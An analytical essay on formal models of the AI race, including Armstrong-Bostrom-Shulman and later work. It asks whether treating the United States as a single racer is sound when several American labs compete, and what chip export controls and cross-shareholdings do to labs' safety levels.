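# Treating the United States as a Single Racer in Models of the AI Race

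## What it means to model a country as one racer

A race model is a formal description of a competition to build a powerful technology first. Each of several players decides how much safety to give up for speed, and the fastest wins a prize. Economists, political scientists and philosophers have applied such models to artificial intelligence since 2013, mostly to find out when competition pushes developers into a disaster that none of them wants. Policy writers use the idea more loosely, to describe a race between two players, America and China. Many conclude that Washington should keep the most advanced AI chips away from China, because a longer American lead would give America more time to be careful.

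On the American side, though, several companies (labs, for short) are building the technology, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, and they compete for the same customers, engineers and chips. Whether it still makes sense to model the race with two racers depends on what a player in the model is supposed to represent, and on who in the real world makes the choice that the model assigns to that player.

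### Speed against safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets up the race model that most later writers start from. Each team has a capability, c, and picks a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team with e = 0 does not care who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

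The model's results depend mostly on the minus sign in c − s, which assumes that precautions slow a racer down, so that assumption needs a defence. Precautions take time, since a lab that tests a model for a month releases it a month later. They take staff, because a researcher who studies how models fail could have been improving the next one. They also take chips that could be training the next model. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on the control of superhuman systems. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) cites press reports that the company broke the promise, and OpenAI disbanded the team in 2024. Competition may or may not have been the reason.

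Some supporters of racing argue that safety researchers learn most from the newest and strongest systems, and that those systems may soon do safety research themselves. If these supporters are right, a slower lab is not necessarily safer, and simply subtracting safety from speed overstates the conflict between the two. The tradeoff would still apply to testing before release and to any other precaution that requires waiting.

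*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models the same conflict as a race played in rounds. A careful player gives up some payoff each round and needs, say, 100 rounds to finish. A player who skips precautions gives up nothing and, at the paper's example speed of 1.5, finishes in about 67, but risks a setback that wipes out its gains. When the prize is large and near and that risk exceeds 1 − 1/1.5, or about 33%, everyone does better if all are careful. But players who copy whoever is doing well settle on caution only when the risk exceeds 1 − 1/4.5, or about 78%. Between those two figures, the population ends up reckless even though everyone would do better if all were careful.

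Other models reach this kind of result using an equilibrium, a set of choices where no player gains by changing only its own. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate it with a table of payoffs, which they attribute to supporters of racing and go on to reject. Two players get 3 each if neither races and 2 each if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each player does better by racing, getting 4 instead of 3 if the other doesn't race and 2 instead of 0 if it does. So the only equilibrium is that both race and get 2 each, even though they would get 3 each if neither raced.

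A model's result depends on the payoffs, and those are the payoffs of whoever the modeller treats as the player. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines two firms that reach a point where the danger of going further outweighs the extra profit. Each firm then prefers to stop if and only if the other stops. When the firms see each other's moves late, racing on can still be an equilibrium, and so can stopping.

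### The country as one player

Modelling a country as one racer means treating it as a unitary actor, a single decision-maker with one set of goals. International relations scholars made this assumption long before anyone modelled an AI race. Cold War strategists such as Thomas Schelling analysed the United States and the Soviet Union as two players in a game, and realists, who explain world politics by the distribution of power among states, openly adopted the assumption as a simplification.

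The classic challenge to treating a state as a single actor came from the political scientist Graham Allison. His *Essence of Decision* (1971) explains the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 in three ways. In the first, each government is a rational chooser weighing costs and benefits. In the second, it is a collection of organisations following their routines, which helps explain why Soviet crews built supposedly secret missile sites to the standard layout and with little camouflage. In the third, policy results from bargaining among officials who want different things, and it may be something none of them chose. Allison thought the unitary-actor model had its uses, but he complained that analysts applied it without noticing and so found a national purpose behind events that had none.

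In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states that each either race towards superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) or pause. They list among the model's limits that real policy comes from many agents playing "nested games" inside each nation. They give a president's four-year election cycle as an example, though rival companies would be at least as good an example.

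Their algebra makes clear how much the assumption matters. Suppose the rival is pausing. The state in front then prefers to pause as well when

C ≥ [W / (1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × P − 1

Here C is the cost of losing control of the technology, relative to the value of a safe win, and W is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1. The safety level of a racing state, s, is set at 0.85, so racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. In the exponential, e is the mathematical constant, not enmity. B is the speed a state gains by racing, which is (1 − s) divided by a number for technological uncertainty. P is the chance that the leading state still loses when both pause.

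With W = 1 and uncertainty at 0.1, values from one of the paper's charts, two level states each have P = 50%. The condition for pausing is then C ≥ 1.59, meaning catastrophe must seem at least 1.59 times as bad as victory seems good. If one state leads by 0.1 on the model's scale, its P falls to 27% and its threshold to 0.39. At a lead of 0.2, its threshold drops below zero, so any cost is enough reason to pause. For the state behind, the threshold rises to 2.79 at a gap of 0.1 and 3.56 at a gap of 0.2.

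In this model, a national lead does make the leader more willing to be careful and the laggard less willing. But P is only the American chance of losing to China, and the lead is one number that combines a whole country's computing power, research progress and GDP, so it isn't any single lab's lead. If two American labs are nearly tied, the one slightly in front has close to an even chance of losing to the other, however far behind the best Chinese lab is. The pause that the formula implies for "the United States" would need someone with the authority to order both labs to pause.

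One can defend modeling a country as one racer because a government can write safety rules that bind every lab on its territory, while no authority can do the same for governments. It is therefore reasonable to worry most about the race between countries. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, similarly argue that regulation is harder beyond the sovereign state. They also observe that critics of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, cite the risk of losing ground to competitors as a reason not to regulate. A country whose government declines to regulate its labs does not fit the single-racer model well, though it could later.

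### Who the players are in published models

Policy arguments usually treat countries as the racers, while formal models vary more. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who set out the case for racing in order to argue against it, describe the racing actor as "most often: the US government". Rendall and colleagues take the parties to be the United States and China.

Political scientists mostly model the racers as states. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, ask when a state will deploy a risky technology before it has learned to make it safe. They find that a bitter adversary that is capable but still behind will cut corners on safety to gamble for the lead. The shared risk then falls if the adversary catches up, which complicates the case for holding a rival back. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*,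 also model states choosing between safety and performance. They conclude that races are usually more dangerous when a small edge in performance brings a large gain in the chance of winning.

Economists tend to model the racers as firms. Fudenberg and Koh do so in *Racing to Ruin* and in a companion paper, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), in which firms can slow down and speed up at will. In a footnote to each paper, they say the analysis may also fit competition between the United States and China. Armstrong and colleagues refer only to "teams", while Han and colleagues refer to participants and give competing countries or companies as examples.

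| Model | Players | What each player decides |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Any number of teams | Safety level, from 0 to 1 |
| Han and colleagues | Unspecified participants, countries or companies | Careful or reckless, round by round |
| *Safety Not Guaranteed* | States | Whether to deploy before the risks are understood |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | States | Safety against performance |
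| Roussel and colleagues | Two states | Race or pause |
| Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin* | Two firms (states in a footnote) | When to stop for good |
| Fudenberg and Koh, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* | Two firms (states in a footnote) | Speed at every moment |

Three of the seven models treat each country as a single player. More importantly, all seven have only one layer of players, so none includes both several companies within one country and a rival country, which is roughly the situation the argument about chips addresses.

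I doubt that a two-firm model can be turned into a two-country model just by relabelling the players and keeping the equations the same. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms care about disaster only because it ends their own profits, and they note that firms that also cared about social losses would find it easier to hold back. A government is, at least in principle, responsible for its citizens' lives, so its payoffs should differ from a firm's. Expecting OpenAI or Google to be as cautious as a modelled state is the opposite mistake, because it assumes that a company has a government's reasons for caution.

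### Chip denial since October 2022

Chip denial means keeping a rival country from getting advanced AI chips and the tools to make them, mainly through export controls. The current American policy began on 7 October 2022, when the Commerce Department required a licence to sell China chips above certain performance thresholds or equipment for making advanced chips. The thresholds covered Nvidia's A100 and H100, which American labs were using to train their models. Nvidia then designed slower versions that fell below the limits. The department tightened the rules in October 2023 to cover these versions, and Nvidia responded with a still weaker chip, the H20.

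The Trump administration stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025 and allowed them again within months, while Chinese authorities discouraged their own companies from buying it. In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a much stronger processor, to approved Chinese customers, with a share of the revenue going to the US government. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues wrote that the US had repeatedly loosened the controls, including by allowing the H200 into China under certain conditions. They took this as a sign that Washington had not consistently adopted a racing posture.

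Allison's book suggests another reading, in which the zigzag in chip export policy results from bargaining. A single racer bent on winning is unlikely to sell its rival better chips, but a chip company wants access to the Chinese market, security officials want that market closed, and a president may care about the revenue. On this reading, the unitary-actor model fails to describe even the policy that its users recommend.

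On Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's definition, a racing government tries to slow its competitors, as denial does, and also refrains from rules that would slow its own developers. A government that does both will lengthen its national lead (the distance between the best American model and the best Chinese one) without using any of it for safety, unless the labs choose to do so.

### From a chip rule to a lab's safety level

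An export rule can affect a lab's safety level only by changing something the lab responds to. There are three plausible ways it could do this.

Denial could remove a close rival, which is the effect most people have in mind, but this depends on who is in second place. In the Armstrong race, when capabilities are public, the leading team's precautions depend only on its lead over the next team. If that next team is Chinese, holding it back widens this lead. If it is a few miles away in San Francisco, the national lead can grow by a year while the company lead, the leading lab's distance from the next lab of any nationality, stays the same.

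The number of chips available to American labs might also change. Factories can make only so many advanced processors at a time, and Nvidia may sell at home the ones it cannot sell in China. The effect on safety is hard to predict. A lab with spare chips could run more safety tests, or it could train a larger model because a competitor is about to. It also matters who gets the chips, since they would widen the leading company's lead if most went to it and narrow that lead if they went to the runner-up.

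Denial could either ease or intensify the rivalry among the American labs. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that OpenAI has argued against particular regulations on the ground that they would hurt America in the race with China. With China well behind, that argument loses force, and Washington might find it easier to impose common rules, or the labs to agree on some. But whichever American company comes first would gain more without a serious Chinese competitor, and labs that expect to divide the market among themselves may race harder.

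A longer national lead over China may or may not change the safety choices of American labs that are still racing each other. It might ease their rivalry, because the labs would fear losing to China less and they, or a government acting for them, could slow down. Or it might leave the rivalry unchanged, because each lab watches its nearest competitor, which is usually American. If a longer lead does ease the rivalry, American labs should speed up when a Chinese lab draws close and slow down when it falls back. If it doesn't, they should speed up just as much when the lab drawing close is American.

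## The Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman race, solved with one American team and then with several

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model, written up in 2013 and published in AI & Society in 2016, is simple enough to solve by hand. Solving it shows how a longer lead over China affects an American leader's safety, and what changes when a second American lab joins the race. The team with the highest score, capability minus safety (c − s), wins, and a rival's safe victory is worth 1 − e to the losers, where e is the enmity between teams.

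Capability and safety share one scale, because taking every precaution sets a team back by exactly one unit of capability. If full precautions would delay a lab by a year, a lead of 0.1 is about five weeks and a lead of 0.6 is about seven months.

The word "enmity" for e is a little misleading. Since a win counts as 1 and a disaster as 0, e is the loss from a rival's victory divided by the loss from a disaster. A company whose owners would lose everything if a competitor won, and also in a disaster, has the maximum e of 1 without hating anyone. A racer that values winning at +1, defeat at 0 and a disaster at −9 loses 1 from defeat and 10 from a disaster, so its e is 0.1. A low e in the Armstrong model therefore already represents a disaster being far worse than defeat, a possibility that Roussel and colleagues present as something their own model adds.

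### How careful the leader can afford to be

Suppose that all teams know each other's capabilities, a case that Armstrong and colleagues call public information. Let D be the gap between the leader and the second team, and let s be the leader's safety level. The second team starts D behind, so it can win only by choosing a safety level below s − D. If it undercuts the leader as narrowly as possible, it wins with a safety level of about s − D, which is also its payoff. If it stays behind, the leader wins and the second team gets (1 − e) × s. So it stays behind as long as

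s − D ≤ (1 − e) × s

which simplifies to

s ≤ D/e

The leader's payoff is s, so it chooses the most safety it can without losing. That level is D/e, or 1 if D/e is greater than 1, and the risk of disaster is 1 minus that level.

The e in this formula is the second team's enmity. The leader's own enmity drops out, because winning with safety s is always better than losing to a rival that took fewer precautions. So while an American lab leads, how careful it is depends on how much the runner-up minds losing, and not on its own fear of a Chinese victory.

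Armstrong and colleagues don't give the second team's safety level, and the result depends on it. A losing team can't cause a disaster in this model, so it does equally well with any safety level that leaves it behind. If it takes no precautions at all, the leader has to cut its safety to D to stay in front. Neither team then gains by changing its choice alone, so this is an equilibrium too. If the stronger team wins ties, every safety level for the leader from D up to D/e (or 1, if D/e is larger) belongs to some equilibrium, and the published formula gives the safest. With D = 0.1 and e = 0.2, the risk of disaster could be anywhere from 50% to 90%, and the formula gives 50%. With e = 1, the leader has only one possible equilibrium safety level.

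Emery-Xu and colleagues give a reason to prefer the safest equilibrium. They add luck to the race, so a higher score only makes winning more likely, and they call the strength of that effect decisiveness, m. For two states with public information, they prove that there is only one equilibrium at any value of m. As luck disappears, the leader's safety in that equilibrium approaches D/e, and the follower's approaches (1 − e) times the leader's. A follower with some chance of winning would have to live with its own safety level if it won, so it won't give up precautions without gaining something in return. Their proof covers only two racers, though, and a real lab in second place may be more reckless than the model's follower.

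### Teams, enmity and information

To get an average risk, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. A large μ means that differences in ability matter more than anything a team can gain by skipping precautions. They solve the race for three states of knowledge: nobody knows any team's capability, even their own; each team knows only its own; or everyone knows everything. With n teams, public information and μ smaller than e, the average risk is 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)), and a larger μ adds another term. Their formulas give these risks at μ = 2:

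| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous, because a close runner-up is more likely. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and μ is large. Only weak teams then cut corners, and the best of five teams is rarely weak. With e = 0.5 and μ = 5, the risk is about 3% for two teams and 1.3% for five. Whenever the risk is above zero, lower enmity reduces it. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that merging teams and building trust between them would usually help.

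Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's most surprising finding is that knowledge makes the race more dangerous. A team that learns a rival is right behind it cuts its precautions, while a team that knows nothing worries only about an average rival. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that this effect depends on how much luck matters. In their example, with μ = 1.44 and enmity 0.9, public information is more dangerous than private information only when m is above about 6. When m is lower, meaning luck matters more, public information is safer, partly because states that discover a wide gap between them compete less.

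What labs in the United States and China know about each other falls somewhere between public and private information, since anyone can test a released model but outsiders don't know exactly what a lab is training. The argument for chip denial relies on something close to public information, because a lab can't relax on account of a lead it doesn't know it has.

### One American lab, then two

In an invented example, America has capability 10.0, China has 9.4, and e is 1. The gap is 0.6, so the American leader chooses a safety level of 0.6 and the risk of disaster is 40%. If chip denial lowers China's capability to 9.0, the gap grows to 1.0, the leader takes every precaution, and the risk falls to zero. With two racers, then, chip denial reduces the risk, as its supporters say.

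Now suppose there are two American labs, one at 10.0 and one at 9.9. The runner-up is now American and only 0.1 behind, so the leader's safety is 0.1 and the risk is 90%. Denial takes China from 9.4 to 9.0 as before, but the risk stays at 90% because the second American lab is still at 9.9.

One could object that an American lab would mind losing to another American lab much less than a Chinese lab would. The original model can't represent this, because it uses the same e for every pair of teams. In a footnote, Armstrong and colleagues mention different levels of enmity as a possible refinement, but they don't work it out. The version below extends their model and is not one of their results.

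Give each rival its own gap to the leader, D, and its own enmity toward the leader, e. Each rival then faces the same choice that the second team faced in the derivation above, so it stays behind if s is no greater than its own D/e. The leader needs every rival to stay behind, which means that s has to satisfy all of these conditions at once. Its safety level is therefore

s = the smallest D/e among all rivals, or 1 if they are all above 1

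China's D/e, with an enmity of 1, is 0.6 before denial and 1.0 after it. The outcome depends on the enmity of the second American lab, which is always 0.1 behind:

| Enmity of the second American lab | Its D/e | Risk before denial | Risk after denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 90% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.125 | 0.8 | 40% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 40% | 0% |

At a domestic enmity of 0.2, the American runner-up still limits the leader more than China does, so denial has no effect. At 0.1, China limits the leader more, and denial removes all of the risk. At 0.125, denial reduces the risk until the American runner-up limits the leader more than China does.

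So denial lowers the risk only when the Chinese rival has the smallest D/e, and only until some other rival does. In the example, the second American lab is six times closer to the leader than China is, so its enmity has to be less than a sixth of China's for denial to lower the risk. Treating the United States as a single racer is harmless under the same condition. Roussel and colleagues defend their two-player model on the grounds that superintelligence requires an immense concentration of computing infrastructure and talent. That is a good reason to leave out most other countries, but not to treat OpenAI and Google as one player.

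The table also shows that denial and lower domestic enmity complement each other. If domestic enmity starts at 1, denial alone does not reduce the risk, while an agreement that lowered domestic enmity to 0.1 would cut it from 90% to 40% without chip controls. Doing both would bring it to zero.

Denial could also raise China's enmity. Armstrong and colleagues suggest sharing technologies between nations and groups as one way to lower enmity, and chip denial is the opposite of sharing. If denial widens China's gap from 0.6 to 0.8 but raises its enmity from 0.7 to 1, China's D/e falls from 0.86 to 0.80, and the risk in a race with one American lab rises from 14% to 20%. Denial helps only if it increases the gap by a larger factor than it increases enmity. The example leaves out any effect of denial on the American labs' own chip supply.

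The rule has a sharp cutoff because the higher score always wins. If luck also affects the outcome, even a distant rival might win, so holding it back always has some effect. If we extend the formula for luck in Emery-Xu and colleagues from two racers to three, with m = 5 (a moderate value in their paper) and every enmity at 1, denial lowers the risk from about 63% to about 60%. In the same calculation without the second American lab, it lowers the risk from 42% to 17%. At this level of luck, the second American lab still cancels most of the benefit of denial.

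### What sets enmity between American labs

Denial has very different effects in this model depending on whether enmity between American labs is closer to 1 or to 0.1, and nobody has measured that enmity. Emery-Xu and colleagues give two reasons why enmity between states can be high, and both apply to companies.

"Racing to the Precipice" gives existing rivalry as one reason for enmity between teams, and presumes that the United States would have taken fewer risks with the atomic bomb if its competitor had been Britain instead of Germany. This suggests low enmity among American labs, which operate under the same laws and could all benefit from medicines that a competitor's AI discovered. Personal history suggests higher enmity in some cases. Elon Musk, for example, co-founded OpenAI, left it, and later sued it while building xAI.

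The other reason is the size of the stakes. Countries are unlikely to cut many corners to build a slightly better fighter jet, even against a bitter rival, because they lose little by coming second. By this logic, enmity among American labs should grow as AI becomes more powerful. A company with the second-best chatbot still has a business, but the second-best lab may be worth very little if the first lab to automate its own research pulls ahead for good.

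Labs can also promise to care less about losing. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, a 2025 paper on how competing labs could work together on safety, quotes OpenAI's concern in its 2018 charter about a late-stage race "without time for adequate safety precautions". In the charter, OpenAI also promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that shares its values and comes close to succeeding first. A lab that kept this promise would have e = 0 toward such a rival, but OpenAI would decide for itself which rivals qualified.

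Shareholdings are a more concrete link. Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic* (2026) reported that Google would own 13.7% of Anthropic and Amazon 14.7% after Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026. NDTV Profit's *Alphabet, Amazon Stakes In Anthropic Boost Profit By Billions* puts Microsoft's stake in OpenAI at 27% in late 2025. Alphabet, Google's parent company, made a profit of $62.6 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and Fortune (2026) reported that nearly half of it came from revaluing shares in private companies, mainly Anthropic.

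The Armstrong model gives a rough estimate of how such a stake affects safety. Suppose only money matters, a losing lab earns nothing from its own AI, and Google is chasing Anthropic. Without a stake, Google's enmity e is 1. With 13.7% of Anthropic, Google gets 0.137 × s if Anthropic wins and s − D if Google overtakes. Google stays behind when s is at most D/(1 − 0.137), so the stake lowers e from 1 to 0.863. If the gap D is 0.1, Anthropic's safety level rises from 0.1 to about 0.116 and the risk falls from 90% to 88%. In the three-way example, chip denial would have an effect only if Google owned more than five-sixths of Anthropic.

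Google's tie to Anthropic is somewhat stronger than its shareholding alone, because Google also sells to Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Anthropic had committed to buying at least five gigawatts of computing capacity from Google Cloud. Even so, these links seem unlikely to add up to anything near five-sixths. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter* values Google's stake at 3.6% to 4% of Alphabet's market value, so Alphabet's investors would probably gain more from a win by Gemini, Google's own AI model.

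Google's stake in Anthropic also can't reduce Anthropic's enmity toward Google, because it gives Anthropic no part of Google's profits. Anthropic's enmity is the one that matters if Google is ahead and Anthropic is chasing. Nor does the stake let Google tell Anthropic to be careful, since Amazon's and Google's shares carry no votes and Anthropic's founders keep control.

Sharing the winner's profits on a much larger scale would have more effect. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, use the Armstrong model to study a pledge by every competitor to give away a share of any enormous profits to good causes. A losing firm then cares less about losing, because the winner keeps less. Let τ be the share that firms pledge, and let d measure how much they dislike seeing the money go to those causes, on the same scale as enmity. The pledge multiplies their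 enmity toward each other by

(1 − τ)/(1 − τd)

With d = 0.4, a leader that is 0.1 ahead of a rival with e = 1 can take every precaution if both firms pledge about 94% of the prize. The leader should want to make even such a large pledge, because its chance of a safe win rises from 10% to 100%. The value it places on that win, including the donations, falls only from 1 to about 0.63.

Bova and colleagues find that firms gain more from such a pledge as the race becomes more dangerous. They propose that it take effect only if all competitors sign. An agreement limited to American labs would leave China's enmity roughly unchanged, but it could lower domestic enmity enough for China to become the binding rival, at which point denying China chips would start to matter. Bova and colleagues also discuss the obvious risk that a company that already has the profits may break its pledge and be powerful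 enough to get away with it. OpenAI had a milder arrangement, a cap on investors' returns, and gave it up in its 2025 restructuring.

### Time, repeated play and several winners

Each team in the Armstrong race chooses its safety level once, and then one team wins. Real labs release new models every few months and see each other's releases, so a lab can slow down when a rival does and speed up again if the rival does. Fudenberg and Koh model this with two firms in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. The result depends on the hazard rate, meaning the chance of disaster per unit of time if none has happened yet. When the hazard rate is low, the firms race. When it is high, pacing (holding development back so that safety work can keep up) is an equilibrium and racing isn't. In between, both are equilibria.

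In that middle range, the same two firms might race or pace depending on what each expects of the other. So a gap of 0.1 between two American labs need not mean a 90% risk, and an agreement between them could move them to the safer equilibrium without any change in China. Fudenberg and Koh find that faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain but doesn't rule out racing, even when safety research advances almost as fast as capabilities can.

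Some models that include time also have more than two labs. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) borrows a scenario with three leading companies from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the paper's illustrative numbers, the dangerous period at full speed lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. If outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it, the chance would fall to about 40%. In every case the paper reports, removing the contest between the labs closes most of the gap between racing and full coordination. This fits the D/e rule, since in both models much of the danger comes from competition between companies, which a longer lead over a foreign rival doesn't remove.

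The Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model also simplifies the race by assuming a single winner. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) uses a model in which developers sell products in every round and share the final prize if they finish together. In one version the prize is 10,000 and the race lasts 100 rounds, so the prize is worth 100 per round, compared with 4 per round from product sales. Another version lasts a million rounds, which makes the prize almost irrelevant, and one danger in that version is that developers will be too cautious about low-risk products. American labs today share features of both versions, since they earn large revenues while hoping for a much larger prize. The more they expect to share the market at the end, the less each loses when another finishes first, and the lower their enmity should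 be.

In the Armstrong race, only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues also solve a version in which the risk depends on both sides' safety levels. Each side then generally takes fewer precautions, because it gets only part of the benefit of its own care. In this version, chip denial could also have a benefit that doesn't depend on the D/e rule. If any lab's unsafe system could cause a disaster, keeping a Chinese lab from building one would remove one source of risk, however closely the American labs were competing.

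## How the division of chips among rival firms changes spending on safety

Teams in the Armstrong race start with a fixed capability, but real labs have to buy theirs, mostly as computing power, and export controls affect that supply. Models in which labs divide resources between speed and safety therefore represent export controls more closely. They can also be used to study what happens if American labs end up with the chips that China doesn't get.

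### One pool of chips, one lab or five

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental work. Each firm splits scarce resources between speed, which raises its chance of building AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance of catastrophe but delays AGI. In the model, dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

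They also find a critical number of firms, above which a firm expects to lose rather than gain from the arrival of AGI but races anyway. As Dziuda explained to the University of Chicago's policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026), a catastrophe hits a firm whether or not it took part, so staying out would not protect it and would give up its chance of winning. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on the risk reverses at the critical number. With few firms, extra resources can make the race safer.

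A small model shows why these results go together. The formulas and numbers are an illustration and not those of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. Suppose n equal labs each have chips k, measured as the chance per year of reaching AGI if the lab used all of them for speed. Each lab puts a share a of its chips into speed and the rest into safety, and if it finishes first, its AI causes a disaster with probability a. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and nothing to the others, while a disaster costs every lab L. With a discount rate of r, a lab's expected payoff is

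[k × a(1 − a) − L × (sum of k × a² over all labs)] / (r + sum of k × a over all labs)

The first term on top is the lab's yearly chance of a safe win. The second is the yearly chance that some lab causes a disaster, multiplied by what the disaster costs. The bottom line turns these yearly rates into a present value. In equilibrium, when all labs are alike, a solves

[n(2 + L) − 1]a² − [n − 1 − 2(1 + L)r/k]a − r/k = 0

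For the table, a disaster is as bad as winning is good (L = 1), the discount rate is 5% a year, and reaching AGI would take two years on average if labs used the whole pool of chips for speed.

| Labs sharing the pool | Risk of disaster | Each lab's expected gain when AGI arrives | Risk if the pool doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.5% | 0.71 | 11.6% |
| 2 | 22.1% | 0.17 | 21.4% |
| 3 | 25.0% | 0 | 25.0% |
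| 4 | 26.5% | −0.08 | 26.8% |
| 5 | 27.3% | −0.13 | 27.8% |

A single lab gains from speed only because it gets the prize earlier. When five labs divide the same chips, each also gains by beating the other four to the prize, and each considers only its own part of the losses a disaster would cause all five. As a result, the five labs put nearly twice as large a share of the chips into speed, and AGI arrives after about 7 years on average instead of 14.

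The critical number of labs in this model is 2 + 1/L, which is 3 here. With fewer labs, each wants AGI to come soon, and this impatience pushes them to spend on speed. If they get more chips, AGI will come soon anyway, so they spend a larger share on safety. With more labs than the critical number, each would rather AGI came later, which makes them hold back a little. Extra chips make them hold back less, because one lab's caution delays AGI less when all the labs are moving fast. Doubling the pool of chips therefore lowers the risk when there is one lab and raises it when there are five.

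Extra chips raise the risk of a disaster when the number of labs exceeds a critical number, which depends on how bad a disaster would be for the people making the decisions. If it would be ten times as bad for them as winning is good, the critical number is 2.1, so extra chips raise the risk in any race with three or more labs. If it would be only a tenth as bad, the critical number is 12, so extra chips would lower the risk in a race with five labs. But that risk would start at about 43%, because labs with so little to lose spend far more on speed. A company can't lose more than it is worth, which limits how bad a disaster can be for it, though its founders and staff can lose a good deal more.

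Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues conclude that resource limits don't always help, and Dziuda suggests combining fewer competitors with more support for those that remain. They also see a possible role for a government project that puts safety ahead of speed, partly because it could make private competitors more careful. In their account, a firm may ask for industry-wide rules because it wants a safer race and can't slow down alone, not necessarily out of public spirit.

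### When each new lab brings its own chips

American labs don't really share one pool of chips. A company that enters the race usually raises its own money and orders its own hardware, so the total grows too. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models this case. Each lab divides its own computing power between customers, capability research and safety research. Safety's share is fixed at 5%, so any extra capability research takes computing power away from customers.

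Li Gan calculates how much each additional month of delay must reduce the cumulative hazard for a racing lab to accept it. With three labs, the required reduction is 8.3% a month. Impatience accounts for 0.25 percentage points of that, and 0.5 points come from each lab counting only its own share of the danger it adds. The remaining 7.5 points come from competition for the prize. The required reduction is 5.0% with two labs and 10.6% with four.

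| Labs | Share of computing power in capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 53% |
| 3 | 50% | 75% |
| 4 | 95% (the maximum) | 81% |

With a single lab, there is no contest and nobody else to harm, so the requirement drops to 0.25% and the chance of catastrophe to about 6%. If we count a Chinese lab as one more equal competitor, treating the United States as a single racer greatly increases the estimated effect of removing that lab. With one American lab, removing the Chinese lab cuts the chance of catastrophe from 53% to about 6%. With three American labs, removing it cuts the chance from 81% to 75%.

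The exact figures deserve little trust, because Gan chose the strength of the contest so that three labs would spend half their computing power on research. Gan also assumes that the danger at a given speed doesn't depend on the number of labs. If each lab instead adds a fixed amount of danger, labs may do less research as their number grows, but the total risk in Gan's calculations still rises as the number of labs increases from one to five.

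Labs respond to a requirement for more safety research by speeding up their other research, which offsets part of the benefit. If every lab had to put 25% of its computing power into safety instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%, but other research would rise from 50% to 75% of computing power, the most the rule would allow. Labs also speed up when safety research becomes 25% more productive, so the risk falls from 75% to 66%, rather than to the 63% it would reach at an unchanged speed.

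Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a firm that can credibly commit to going slower should get its competitors to slow down too. But Gan finds that, with three labs, the others respond to one lab's small act of restraint by slowing down only if the prize is more than three times what each lab keeps regardless of who wins. If the prize is smaller, they speed up. Neither model settles which response is more likely among real labs, because both leave out the incentives created by labs' products and investors.

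Labs can also gain speed without moving any chips, by releasing a system before they finish testing it. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study two firms that can each release now or test first and release later. An early release gains market share and shows everyone whether the technology is safe. If releasing first brings a large advantage, both firms may release too early. This is more likely when their systems are similar, because a firm whose system proves safe can then expect its rival's to be safe too, which makes being first more valuable. Sometimes each firm releases early only because it expects the other to, or each may wait for the other to find out whether the technology is safe. Choi and colleagues attribute the advantage of being first to user data, models that help build their successors, and the cost of switching products. American labs would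 still have those advantages over each other if China fell far behind. The model assumes that a firm can withdraw an unsafe system, so early release is less dangerous in the model than it would be with an AI nobody could recall.

### Dearer chips, cheaper chips and a subsidy for one lab

In the illustration with one to five labs, safety depends only on how a lab divides its chips, so doubling a lab's chips without changing how it divides them leaves it exactly as safe. In reality, more chips might make a lab safer by letting it use its safety team much better, or less safe because the stronger model it builds might be much harder to control.

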